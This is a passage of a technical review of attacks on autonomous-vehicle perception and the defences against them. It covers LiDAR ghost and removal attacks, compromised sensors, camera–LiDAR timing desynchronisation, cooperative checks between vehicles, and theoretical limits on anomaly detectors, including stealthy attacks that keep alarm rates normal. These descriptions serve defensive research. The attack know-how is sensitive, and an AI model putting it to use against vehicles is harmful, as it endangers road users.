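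The group describes ten runs for each attack and scenario. Four attacks in the two fog-free weather conditions it lists would make 80 runs, and a single miss would lower the rate to 98.75%. The 99.5% must therefore come from a larger set of scenarios or a different way of counting. In fog, the success rate was zero for this check and for both defences compared with it. The detector's boxes flickered, and the program could not find enough reliable points.

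The check also raised false alarms on motorways, where higher speed left fewer stable points to follow. The group says these alarms affected the part that monitors the vehicle's own position, but gives no rate. The test for dropped objects has a more basic weakness, because detectors often miss an object for a frame or change its class without any attack, while the points on the object continue to match. The rule as written would raise an alarm each time, so it is better at detecting errors than at identifying attackers.

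The check also needs an earlier box to predict from, so it cannot find a pedestrian who was hidden from the start. The experiments did not cover ghosts, although the paper lists false obstacles among the errors its approach is meant to address. In real-world trials, the group drove a small ground robot towards a stop sign with printed patches on or near it, and the check detected both a hidden sign and a misclassified one.

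### Comparing overlapping cameras

End-to-end driving systems have no object list, so they cannot use these comparisons of boxes and classes. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) checks the camera images instead. Its detector takes two successive frames from each of three cameras with overlapping views. One part of the network compares the left, centre and right images, and another compares the two frames. The detector labels the input as normal or as one of three known attacks.

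The attacks imitate camera blur caused by sound, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and ghost objects added digitally through faint changes to the pixels. Even brief attacks can affect driving. In simulation, the ghost attack reduced one driving system's score from 100 to 60 when it altered only every eleventh frame, or about two frames a second. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The scores came from a single route and varied erratically. Another driving system scored 74 without an attack and 100 under some forms of interference, so small differences in score mean little.

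AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 890 with ghosts and 1,780 normal ones, and took 0.16 ms per sample. Even with no false alarms in the 1,780 normal samples, the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.17%. At the simulation's 20 frames a second, that would mean about two false alarms a minute.

It is unclear how much of the perfect score comes from comparing cameras and frames. AD² also recognised the test samples in which all the cameras were attacked in both frames, which left no clean image for comparison. It had seen the same three attacks in training and may have learned their visual traces. CyberDet, an older detector designed for image classification, reached 98.1%. Sahu and colleagues did not test AD² against attackers who knew about it, and they leave real-world trials to later work. A ghost object that looked right from all three cameras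 would be a much better test of consistency.

### Comparing one vehicle's scan with another's

A sensor on another vehicle sees the scene from a different position, which makes it harder to falsify both views at once. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference in position to check LiDAR data. They assume that a laser attacker can reach only one vehicle's LiDAR at a time, so false points in one vehicle's scan will be missing from a neighbouring vehicle's scan.

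Vehicle A, which is under attack, receives the position and point cloud of its neighbour, vehicle B, and converts the points to its own coordinates. It removes the ground and any walls already on its map. For each scan, it then marks the areas of road that could be occupied. Each area includes an object and the shadow behind it, because a real object could be hidden there. The calculation uses the same geometry as Shadow-Catcher. Vehicle A also widens each area slightly to allow for measurement noise and the gaps between laser points.

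Vehicle A then checks whether its own points lie inside B's occupied areas. It starts with points in the boxes reported by its detector, removes them, and examines what remains:

| Points in A's scan | Position relative to B's occupied areas | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a detector's box | At least partly outside | Ghost object |
| Inside a detector's box | Entirely inside | Real object |
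| Outside every box | At least partly outside | Removal attack |
| Outside every box | Entirely inside | Removal attack hidden from B, or adversarial object |

In a removal attack, false points in front of a real object replace the points that the LiDAR would have recorded from it. An adversarial object is a real object whose shape the detector fails to recognise. Vehicle B's LiDAR also records such an object, so the scans agree even though the detector reports nothing. The last row covers two attacks because the comparison cannot separate them. The row would probably also include an ordinary object that the detector had missed, such as a fallen box. The vehicle should avoid the box too, but an attack alarm would be wrong.

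### Driving around what both vehicles report

Vehicle A does not need to know the exact cause to drive safely. It treats a place as unsafe if both scans mark it as occupied. If A sees a ghost on a road that B sees as empty, the occupied areas do not overlap and A can continue. If false points hide a pedestrian from A, A still marks the shadow behind those points as occupied. Vehicle B sees the pedestrian directly, so both scans mark that spot as occupied and A avoids it.

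Zhang and colleagues prove that the overlap contains every real obstacle in the area that both vehicles scan, under their assumptions about the sensors and attacks. A real object is either visible in a scan or hidden behind something else, and the program marks its location as occupied in both cases. The overlap may also contain empty road, so the vehicle may take a wider path than it needs to.

The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again with new data. At each step, it must satisfy a condition called a control barrier function:

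h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

Here h measures how far the vehicle is outside the unsafe area, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If h is 5 m and γ is 0.2, h must be at least 4 m after one step and at least 3.2 m after two. The vehicle can approach the unsafe area more and more slowly but cannot enter it.

The group tested the comparison in Carla with two vehicles 20 m apart. It gave the right result in all four cases: no attack, a ghost, a removal attack partly visible to B and one hidden from B. In a separate simulation, the controller drove a car about 9 m to its target without entering an unsafe area. The tests did not include an adversarial object or measure how often the method raises false alarms in traffic. The four successful cases show that the logic can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it will.

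### Where the second vehicle cannot help

The neighbour, B, needs a clear view of the area where A detects the object. In heavy traffic, a van may block B's view of the road in front of A. If a ghost appears in the space hidden by the van, all its points lie inside B's occupied area, so A accepts it as real. This error is cautious, but it still lets the attacker stop A. The proof applies only within the area that both vehicles scan. If no suitably equipped vehicle is nearby, A has only its own sensors.

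Errors in position and timing can be more dangerous. If B's reported heading is wrong by 1°, an object 40 m from B appears 0.7 m from its true position. If the scans are 0.1 s apart, a car moving at 60 km/h travels 1.7 m between them. The method's safety margin covers sensor noise and gaps between points, but does not explicitly cover these errors. They could put part of a real car outside B's occupied area, so that A labels the car a ghost. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, a sideways error of 0.7 m could leave little or no overlap between the two vehicles' areas, and A might treat the spot as safe. Larger margins would reduce this risk, but would also block more empty road and let more ghosts pass as real. An attacker may also disturb the timing between sensors on purpose, which the next section discusses.

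The method also depends on B sending true data. Zhang and colleagues assume at most one attack at a time and do not consider a neighbour that sends false data. Because A avoids only places that both scans mark as occupied, a false report of empty road from B could remove a real pedestrian from A's unsafe area. Avoiding every place that either scan marks as occupied would prevent that error, but B could then stop A with a false report of an obstacle, so neither rule handles both kinds of false report when there are only two sources.

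With a third vehicle, a majority vote could outweigh one false report if the other two vehicles had a clear view. The vote would not help if one attacker controlled two of the three senders or sent data under two identities. The vehicle could also refuse to discard an object from its own scan when the object has a solid shape and a clear shadow, whatever a neighbour reports. That rule would protect a real pedestrian from a false report, but it would also make the vehicle keep a ghost that was dense enough.

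## When the attacker controls the sensor data

A second sensor or a second vehicle helps only if the attacker has not altered both sides of the comparison. Altering both is often hard from the roadside. An attacker who alters data inside a sensor or on the vehicle's own network is free of the physical limits on lasers and patches. CARLO and Shadow-Catcher were built for attackers who could place at most 200 false points in a narrow angle. Malicious code inside a LiDAR can change the distance of every point in the frame, so in principle it could give a ghost car about 2,000 points, as many as a real car has, with an empty shadow behind it.

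ADoPT and Shadow-Catcher both check LiDAR data only against other data from the same LiDAR. ADoPT compares a new frame with older frames, and Shadow-Catcher compares a bounding box with the points around it. An attacker who controls the LiDAR therefore supplies both sides of each comparison, and agreement shows only that the false data are consistent.

### One compromised sensor

In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied how much damage one compromised sensor could do. They assumed that malicious code had entered a camera or LiDAR, for example through a tampered part or a software update. The attacker could read and change that sensor's data but had no access to the vehicle's computers. The attacker also did not know in advance where the sensor was mounted, which other sensors the vehicle had or what was on the road. The results here come from the paper's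 March 2025 version.

The attacker also had to work in real time and keep to the sensor's data format. A LiDAR reports distances for a fixed set of beam directions, so the attacker could change the distances but not the directions. The vehicle can also count the points and check the timing of the data packets, and all the attacks in the study were designed to pass these basic checks.

Before testing attacks, Hallyburton and colleagues looked at which sensor mattered more to EagerMOT, a tracker that combines camera and LiDAR detections. Random errors with a standard deviation of 100 pixels in the camera's boxes hardly changed the tracking results, but errors of 0.5 m in the LiDAR's boxes made them much worse. The group concludes that attacks on the camera alone have little effect on safety, and concentrates on LiDAR. However, random noise is a weak substitute for a deliberate attack on a camera,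 and one tracker in the timing tests described below depended more on the camera than on the LiDAR.

In two demonstrations using Apollo with the Carla simulator, the attacker altered only the LiDAR data, though Apollo also had a camera. In one, a ghost object made the vehicle brake hard on a clear road. In the other, the attacker replaced current LiDAR frames with old ones, and the vehicle drove into a stopped car. The paper gives no success rates for these runs.

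### Which sensor combinations failed

For larger tests, the group used 36 KITTI scenes of 150 frames and 135 nuScenes scenes of 40 frames. It tried five LiDAR attacks on four designs:

- LiDAR only.
- Ordinary fusion, in which one tracker combines the camera's flat boxes with the LiDAR's 3D boxes.
- Fusion with a monitor, which also flags any track that one sensor supports much more strongly than the other.
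- Separate tracks, in which the software estimates 3D positions from the camera images alone, tracks objects separately for each sensor and then compares the two sets of tracks.

The monitor corrects a weakness in how trackers decide that an object is real. Many trackers keep a score for each track, the logarithm of the odds that the object exists. A matching detection raises the score. A miss changes it by:

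change = log(1 − P)

Here P is the chance that the sensor detects a real object in one frame. If P is 0.9 for the camera, each miss lowers the score by 2.3. Suppose each LiDAR match adds 3. A ghost that appears only in the LiDAR data then gains 0.7 per frame and scores 7 after ten frames. If the initial odds were even, the tracker calculates a 99.9% probability that the ghost is real, even though the camera has never detected it. If each sensor has its own score, the LiDAR score is 30 and the camera score is −23, and the monitor flags the gap.

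The table gives the KITTI results for four of the attacks. Each cell shows the extra false tracks per frame, followed by the extra missed tracks, compared with the same design without an attack.

| Attack on the LiDAR data | LiDAR only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost object | 0.86 / 0.08 | 0.44 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Real object at a false distance | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.53 | −0.01 / 0.41 |
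| Old frames in reverse order | 1.36 / 1.51 | 2.22 / 1.45 | 0.35 / 1.46 | −0.03 / 0.83 |
| Real object removed | −0.03 / 0.49 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.00 / 0.42 | −0.01 / 0.43 |

Ordinary fusion halved the false tracks from ghosts but did worse than LiDAR alone against two other attacks. Part of the reason may be that this tracker was untuned and produced many false tracks even in normal driving. The monitor dealt well with simple ghosts but less well with real objects that appeared at a false distance, because a 2D camera box gives an object's direction but not its distance. Keeping separate camera and LiDAR tracks stopped almost all false tracks, because the camera's distance estimate no longer agreed with the LiDAR's.

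Neither defence solved the problem of missed objects, and for removed objects both made it worse. With ordinary fusion, removing an object from the LiDAR data caused only 0.06 extra missed tracks per frame, probably because the camera could still keep the track going. With the monitor, the figure was 0.42. On nuScenes it rose from 0.15 to 0.28. Hallyburton and colleagues explain that neither defence can tell a false object in one sensor's data from a real object that is missing from the other's. Both treat the object as false and remove it, which can help an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian.

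The group also measured safety with a set of rules for safe distances between vehicles, known as responsibility-sensitive safety. The next table shows the share of KITTI scenes in which the attack increased the number of frames the vehicle classified as unsafe.

| Attack on the LiDAR data | LiDAR only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost object | 97% | 56% | 25% | 3% |
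| Real object at a false distance | 65% | 60% | 35% | 0% |
| Old frames in reverse order | 36% | 44% | 17% | 14% |
| Real object removed | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

This measure counts only scenes in which the vehicle perceives a danger that does not exist, so the last row understates the danger of removal. A vehicle that has lost track of a pedestrian perceives a safe road, and the measure leaves out this more dangerous error. The paper acknowledges the omission and recommends simulator tests to cover it. The 0% for separate tracks is good evidence against false emergency stops, but it does not show whether the vehicle would collide with hidden objects.

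The paper's summary is also slightly more favourable than its detailed results. The summary reports that separate tracks reduced safety-critical incidents to under 5% for every attack, which is true only if the KITTI and nuScenes scenes are pooled. It also reports that ghost attacks against the monitor succeeded less than 20% of the time, but the detailed safety figures are 25% on KITTI and 22% on nuScenes.

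Some of the attacks may be hard to run inside a real sensor. The malicious code has to find an object before it can remove or displace it, and the group used a neural network for this. The group notes that a sensor may not have enough computing power to run one. It did not test the attacks on a physical LiDAR or vehicle, citing prices of more than $30,000 and $75,000 for two common sensors.

### Disturbed timing between camera and LiDAR

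An attacker can also cause errors without changing any image or point cloud. Cameras typically record 30 to 60 frames a second and LiDARs 10 to 20, so the software has to pair images with point clouds. It usually matches those with the closest timestamps, if the difference is within a set tolerance. It does not check whether their contents agree.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) studies incorrect sensor timestamps, which cause the software to combine an image from one moment with a point cloud from another. The paper assumes that the attacker has access to the vehicle's internal network and detailed knowledge of its sensors.

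The group tested two detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data, MVXNet on KITTI and BEVFusion on nuScenes. The table gives average precision before and after a one-frame delay.

| Detector and object | Delayed sensor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | LiDAR | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | LiDAR | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet, cyclists | LiDAR | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion, cars | LiDAR | 88.8 | 30.5 |
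| BEVFusion, pedestrians | LiDAR | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion, cars | Both | 88.8 | 9.6 |

Delaying only the camera had almost no effect on MVXNet and reduced BEVFusion's result for cars by 7.4%.

Many of the detections lost in the fall from 84.1 to 9.7 were probably boxes a metre or two out of place, which is a serious error but a different one from missing the car entirely. Average precision counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true box by enough, and delayed LiDAR data tend to put boxes where the objects used to be. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h gets 1.7 m closer to a parked car between one KITTI frame and the next. If the parked car's box is 4 m long, its old and new positions overlap by (4 − 1.7) / (4 + 1.7), or 40%. KITTI's usual test for cars requires 70%, so it would count this car as missed.

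Tracking depended more on the camera. Shahriar and colleagues tested one tracker, MMF-JDT, on cars in KITTI. A three-frame camera delay lowered its tracking accuracy by 73%, on a score that combines missed objects, false objects and identity changes. They suggest that trackers use the detail in camera images to tell one car from another.

Tracking accuracy fell by 1.4% when data from both sensors arrived five frames late, and by 60.5% when the delays were random, up to five frames. The equal delay barely lowers this score, but it leaves the vehicle with a list of tracked objects that is half a second old. At 60 km/h, a parked car would be about 8 m closer than the list showed. Data from the two sensors would still be consistent with each other and with earlier frames, so most of the checks in earlier sections would not flag the delay.

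In simulated drives with Autoware, delayed LiDAR data caused a head-on collision with an oncoming truck that the software had missed. In another run, the vehicle braked for a car that had already passed. The group demonstrated each failure once and did not test a physical vehicle.

*Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (Finkenzeller, Roberts et al.) found a similar pattern in four detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data in different ways. All four became less accurate as delays increased, and LiDAR delays did far more harm than camera delays. The detector that combined the raw data at the start was the most robust.

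### Detecting disturbed timing

Shahriar and colleagues argue that earlier consistency checks would miss these attacks. PercepGuard tests whether an object moves like others of its class, and a car in an old LiDAR frame still moves like a car. PhyScout looks for conflicts across space and time, but small timing errors may not cause obvious ones. They did not run either check, so this is a reasoned prediction.

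The paper tested its own detector, which uses a network to convert images and point clouds into a common form so their contents can be compared. The detector measures how similar the two are across three successive frames and flags patterns that differ from normal driving. The paper reports the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked sample gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

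| Delay pattern | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.968 | 0.985 |
| Random | 0.918 | 0.881 |

Random delays are harder to detect because some frames still line up. The group warns that the detector may do worse on unfamiliar roads and against attackers who adapt to it. These figures also do not measure how often a vehicle would raise a false alarm with the detector at a useful setting.

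*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, introduces a detector called AION. It searches for the best alignment between a recent series of camera images and a series of LiDAR point clouds. In normal driving, each image matches the point cloud with the same timestamp. If the best match is consistently earlier or later, the timing is probably wrong. AION's average area under the curve was 0.949 when the attacker delayed only the camera, 0.950 when the attacker delayed only the LiDAR, and 0.920 for most attacks on both. This method would probably miss an equal delay in both sensors, because every image would still match its point cloud.

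Sensors are never perfectly aligned, even without an attack, so a detector needs to know how much misalignment to expect. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026) lets designers specify which samples should go together. In a test with a camera and a LiDAR, this measured misalignment more accurately than earlier definitions did. The work is about ordinary timing errors, but measuring them better could also help set an attack detector's thresholds.

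### A limit that applies to every detector

All these results describe particular detectors, and a better one might always come along. Probability theory sets a limit that no detector can exceed. It depends on how much the data under attack differ from normal data, a difference called the total variation distance. To calculate it, take every possible reading, find the difference between its probability in normal driving and under attack, add up the sizes of these differences and halve the sum:

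distance = ½ × Σ |p_normal − p_attack|

A distance of 0 means that the two kinds of data follow exactly the same pattern. A distance of 1 means that they never overlap. The limit is:

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ distance

Any detector flags some set of readings. Its false positive rate is the probability of that set in normal driving, and its true positive rate is the probability of the same set under attack. The total variation distance is the largest gap between these two probabilities for any set, so no detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than that distance. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) uses the same limit in another form, in which the share of attacks missed plus the false positive rate is at least 1 minus the distance.

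If the distance is 0.05 and a designer accepts false alarms in 5% of normal cases, the detector can catch at most 10% of attacks. At the first section's rate of one attacked frame in 10,000, it would correctly flag at most ten frames in a million and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

The real figure may be lower still. Suppose a sensor gives only three possible readings:

| Reading | Normal driving | Under attack |
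|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 55% |
| Medium | 30% | 32% |
| High | 10% | 13% |

The differences are 5, 2 and 3 percentage points. Half their sum is 5 points, so the distance is 0.05. High readings are the most suspicious, but flagging all of them would give a 10% false positive rate. To keep the rate at 5%, the detector can flag only a random half of them, which catches 6.5% of attacks.

The limit also means that the distance must be at least a detector's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. In its designers' tests, ADoPT flagged 97.2% of frames with dense ghost cars and 4.5% of normal ones, so the distance between those two sets of frames was at least about 0.93, a large difference. A poor result does not show that the distance is small, since another detector might do better with the same data. Nobody has measured the distance for real traffic and a capable inside attacker, so the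 limit cannot be used to predict how many attacks a particular check will catch.

Time can help the defender, because a detector may use a whole series of frames, and small differences add up. Khazraei and colleagues measure this with a second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which simply adds across frames if the frames are independent. It limits the distance:

distance ≤ √(1 − e^(−divergence))

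If each frame adds 0.001, the distance is at most 0.03 after one frame, 0.31 after 100 and 0.80 after 1,000. An attack that is almost undetectable in each frame may become detectable after a minute or two. To stay hidden indefinitely, an attacker has to keep the total across all frames small.

### Residual checks and alarm rates

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows that a simple limit on residuals does little to restrict a powerful attacker. The detector raises an alarm when d², the measure from the first section's worked example, exceeds a set limit. The attacker knows the system perfectly and can read and change every sensor's data.

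Such an attacker can keep every residual below the limit, so the detector never raises an alarm. The absence of alarms could itself reveal the attack. With a 1% false positive rate, 1,000 independent normal measurements would produce about ten alarms, and the chance of none is about 1 in 23,000. Hashemi and colleagues therefore also consider attacks that keep the alarm rate at its normal level. A monitor that only counts alarms would miss these attacks, however large the residuals were when an alarm occurred. Recording the size of those residuals as well would reveal unusually large ones.

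The damage also depends on how the system behaves without correction. If it would settle on its own, an attack that keeps every residual below the detection threshold can cause only a bounded deviation. The deviation may grow without limit if small errors grow when the controller does not correct them.

### Attacks that no anomaly detector reveals

Khazraei and colleagues extend this idea from one type of detector to all detectors. They consider a vehicle that steers using camera images and other sensors. They call an attack stealthy if no detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than a small number ε. If ε is 0.01, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would catch at most 6% of such attacks.

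They prove that such an attack can exist and still push the vehicle far from its intended path. The proof needs several conditions:

- Without control, the vehicle's errors grow. A car that points 1° away from its lane at 25 m/s moves 0.44 m sideways every second if nobody steers.
- With control and true data, the vehicle returns quickly to its path.
- The attacker knows how the vehicle moves in response to its controls.
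- The attacker can falsify the camera images and the other sensor readings that the controller and detector use.

There are also mathematical limits on how sharply the vehicle's motion and the controller's response can change. For nonlinear motion, which is the general case, how well the attack stays hidden depends on how accurately the attacker knows the vehicle's true position and movement. With exact knowledge, the attacker can make ε as close to zero as they like. Without it, they must trade off staying hidden against moving the vehicle further. For linear motion, the attacker does not need to know the vehicle's current state.

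The false data show a vehicle staying in its lane while the real one drifts. Better control can make this attack harder to detect. A good controller seems to correct small disturbances quickly, so traces of the attack's start soon fade from the data. More accurate perception can also help the attacker, because it makes normal-looking data easier to predict. Deliberately making either worse would be a poor defence, since the vehicle would drive less safely all the time.

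The group illustrated the theorem with a simulated car that kept to its lane at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The attacker falsified the camera images and the measured heading. One detector checked the size of each residual, and the other added up small deviations over time. Both had a false positive rate of 5%. The attack moved the car away from the centre of its lane, but the average number of alarms over 1,000 runs was the same as before the attack. The simulation tested only two detectors, but the theorem covers every detector that uses the same data.

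The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a vehicle that does not meet them may still be open to a stealthy attack. The argument does not apply to a vehicle that meets them if the attacker cannot reach one of its sensors. The theorem also proves only that suitable false images exist, not that an attacker could produce them in time on a real road.

### From the vehicle's own position to other objects

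The limit on detectors applies directly to lists of tracked objects. It holds whether the data are steering angles, camera images or point clouds, and whether the detector uses shadows, movement or a neural network. Extra processing cannot overcome it, because a check that uses only the tracker's boxes has no more information than the sensor data that produced them, and usually has less.

The stealth theorem does not apply as directly to object lists, because it depends on a feedback loop. False data about the vehicle's own position change its steering and therefore its real position, but false data about a parked car do not move that car. The theorem also covers an error that starts small and grows, whereas a ghost object can appear all at once and a pedestrian can vanish between two frames. The work of Khazraei and colleagues contains no equivalent theorem for object lists.

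Some features of tracking help an attacker. A vehicle can predict its own movement fairly well from its steering and braking commands, but it has no such data for other cars. Its predictions for them therefore need wider margins, which leave more room for a false path. Objects also appear and disappear all the time in normal traffic, and data that has omitted a pedestrian from the start may look normal.

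A street scene is harder to fake perfectly than the lane-keeping example, where the false data had to describe only one vehicle's position and heading. A street contains dozens of objects that block each other from view, cast shadows in the point cloud and react to one another. Several kinds of sensor record them, and the scene changes when the vehicle brakes. The attacker in the Hallyburton study controlled only the LiDAR, and the design with separate tracks removed nearly all of the false objects. An attacker who also controlled the camera would not face a comparison with genuine camera data.

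### What restores a reference

Authentication protects data sent from the sensor to the computer. The sensor adds a cryptographic code to each message, and the computer uses the code to check who sent the message and whether anyone has changed it. This blocks many attacks on the vehicle's network but not malicious software inside the sensor, because the sensor would add a valid code to false data. Hallyburton and colleagues make the same point about tampered parts, which are inside the usual cryptographic protection.

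A valid code does not prove that the data are recent either. Finkenzeller and colleagues assumed that all sensor data were authentic and unchanged, and delays alone still made all four detectors less accurate. Shahriar and colleagues therefore recommend signed timestamps from a hardware clock in the sensor, numbered messages and several independent sources of time. A computer with a trustworthy clock could then reject a half-second-old frame even if the camera and LiDAR agreed. Shahriar's group did not test these measures and notes that they add processing work.

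Exposing false data from inside a sensor requires a source that the attacker has not compromised and that measures something the attack changes. A camera that reported only an object's direction did little to expose a false distance, while one that also estimated distance did much better. PercepGuard lost much of its advantage when the attacker controlled the speed sensor as well as the camera. A comparison between vehicles works only if the other vehicle sends true data.

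| Protection | Data changed on the network | Data delayed on the network | Data changed inside the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated messages | Detects | May miss | Misses |
| Authenticated messages with trusted capture times | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Uncompromised sensor with a view of the same object | Can detect | Can detect | Can detect |

Two sensors of different types may not be independent. One intrusion could compromise both if they share a software update system or a parts supplier. When a compromised sensor and an uncompromised one disagree about an object, the vehicle could slow down until another source confirms the object or rules it out, instead of discarding it as the designs in the Hallyburton study did.
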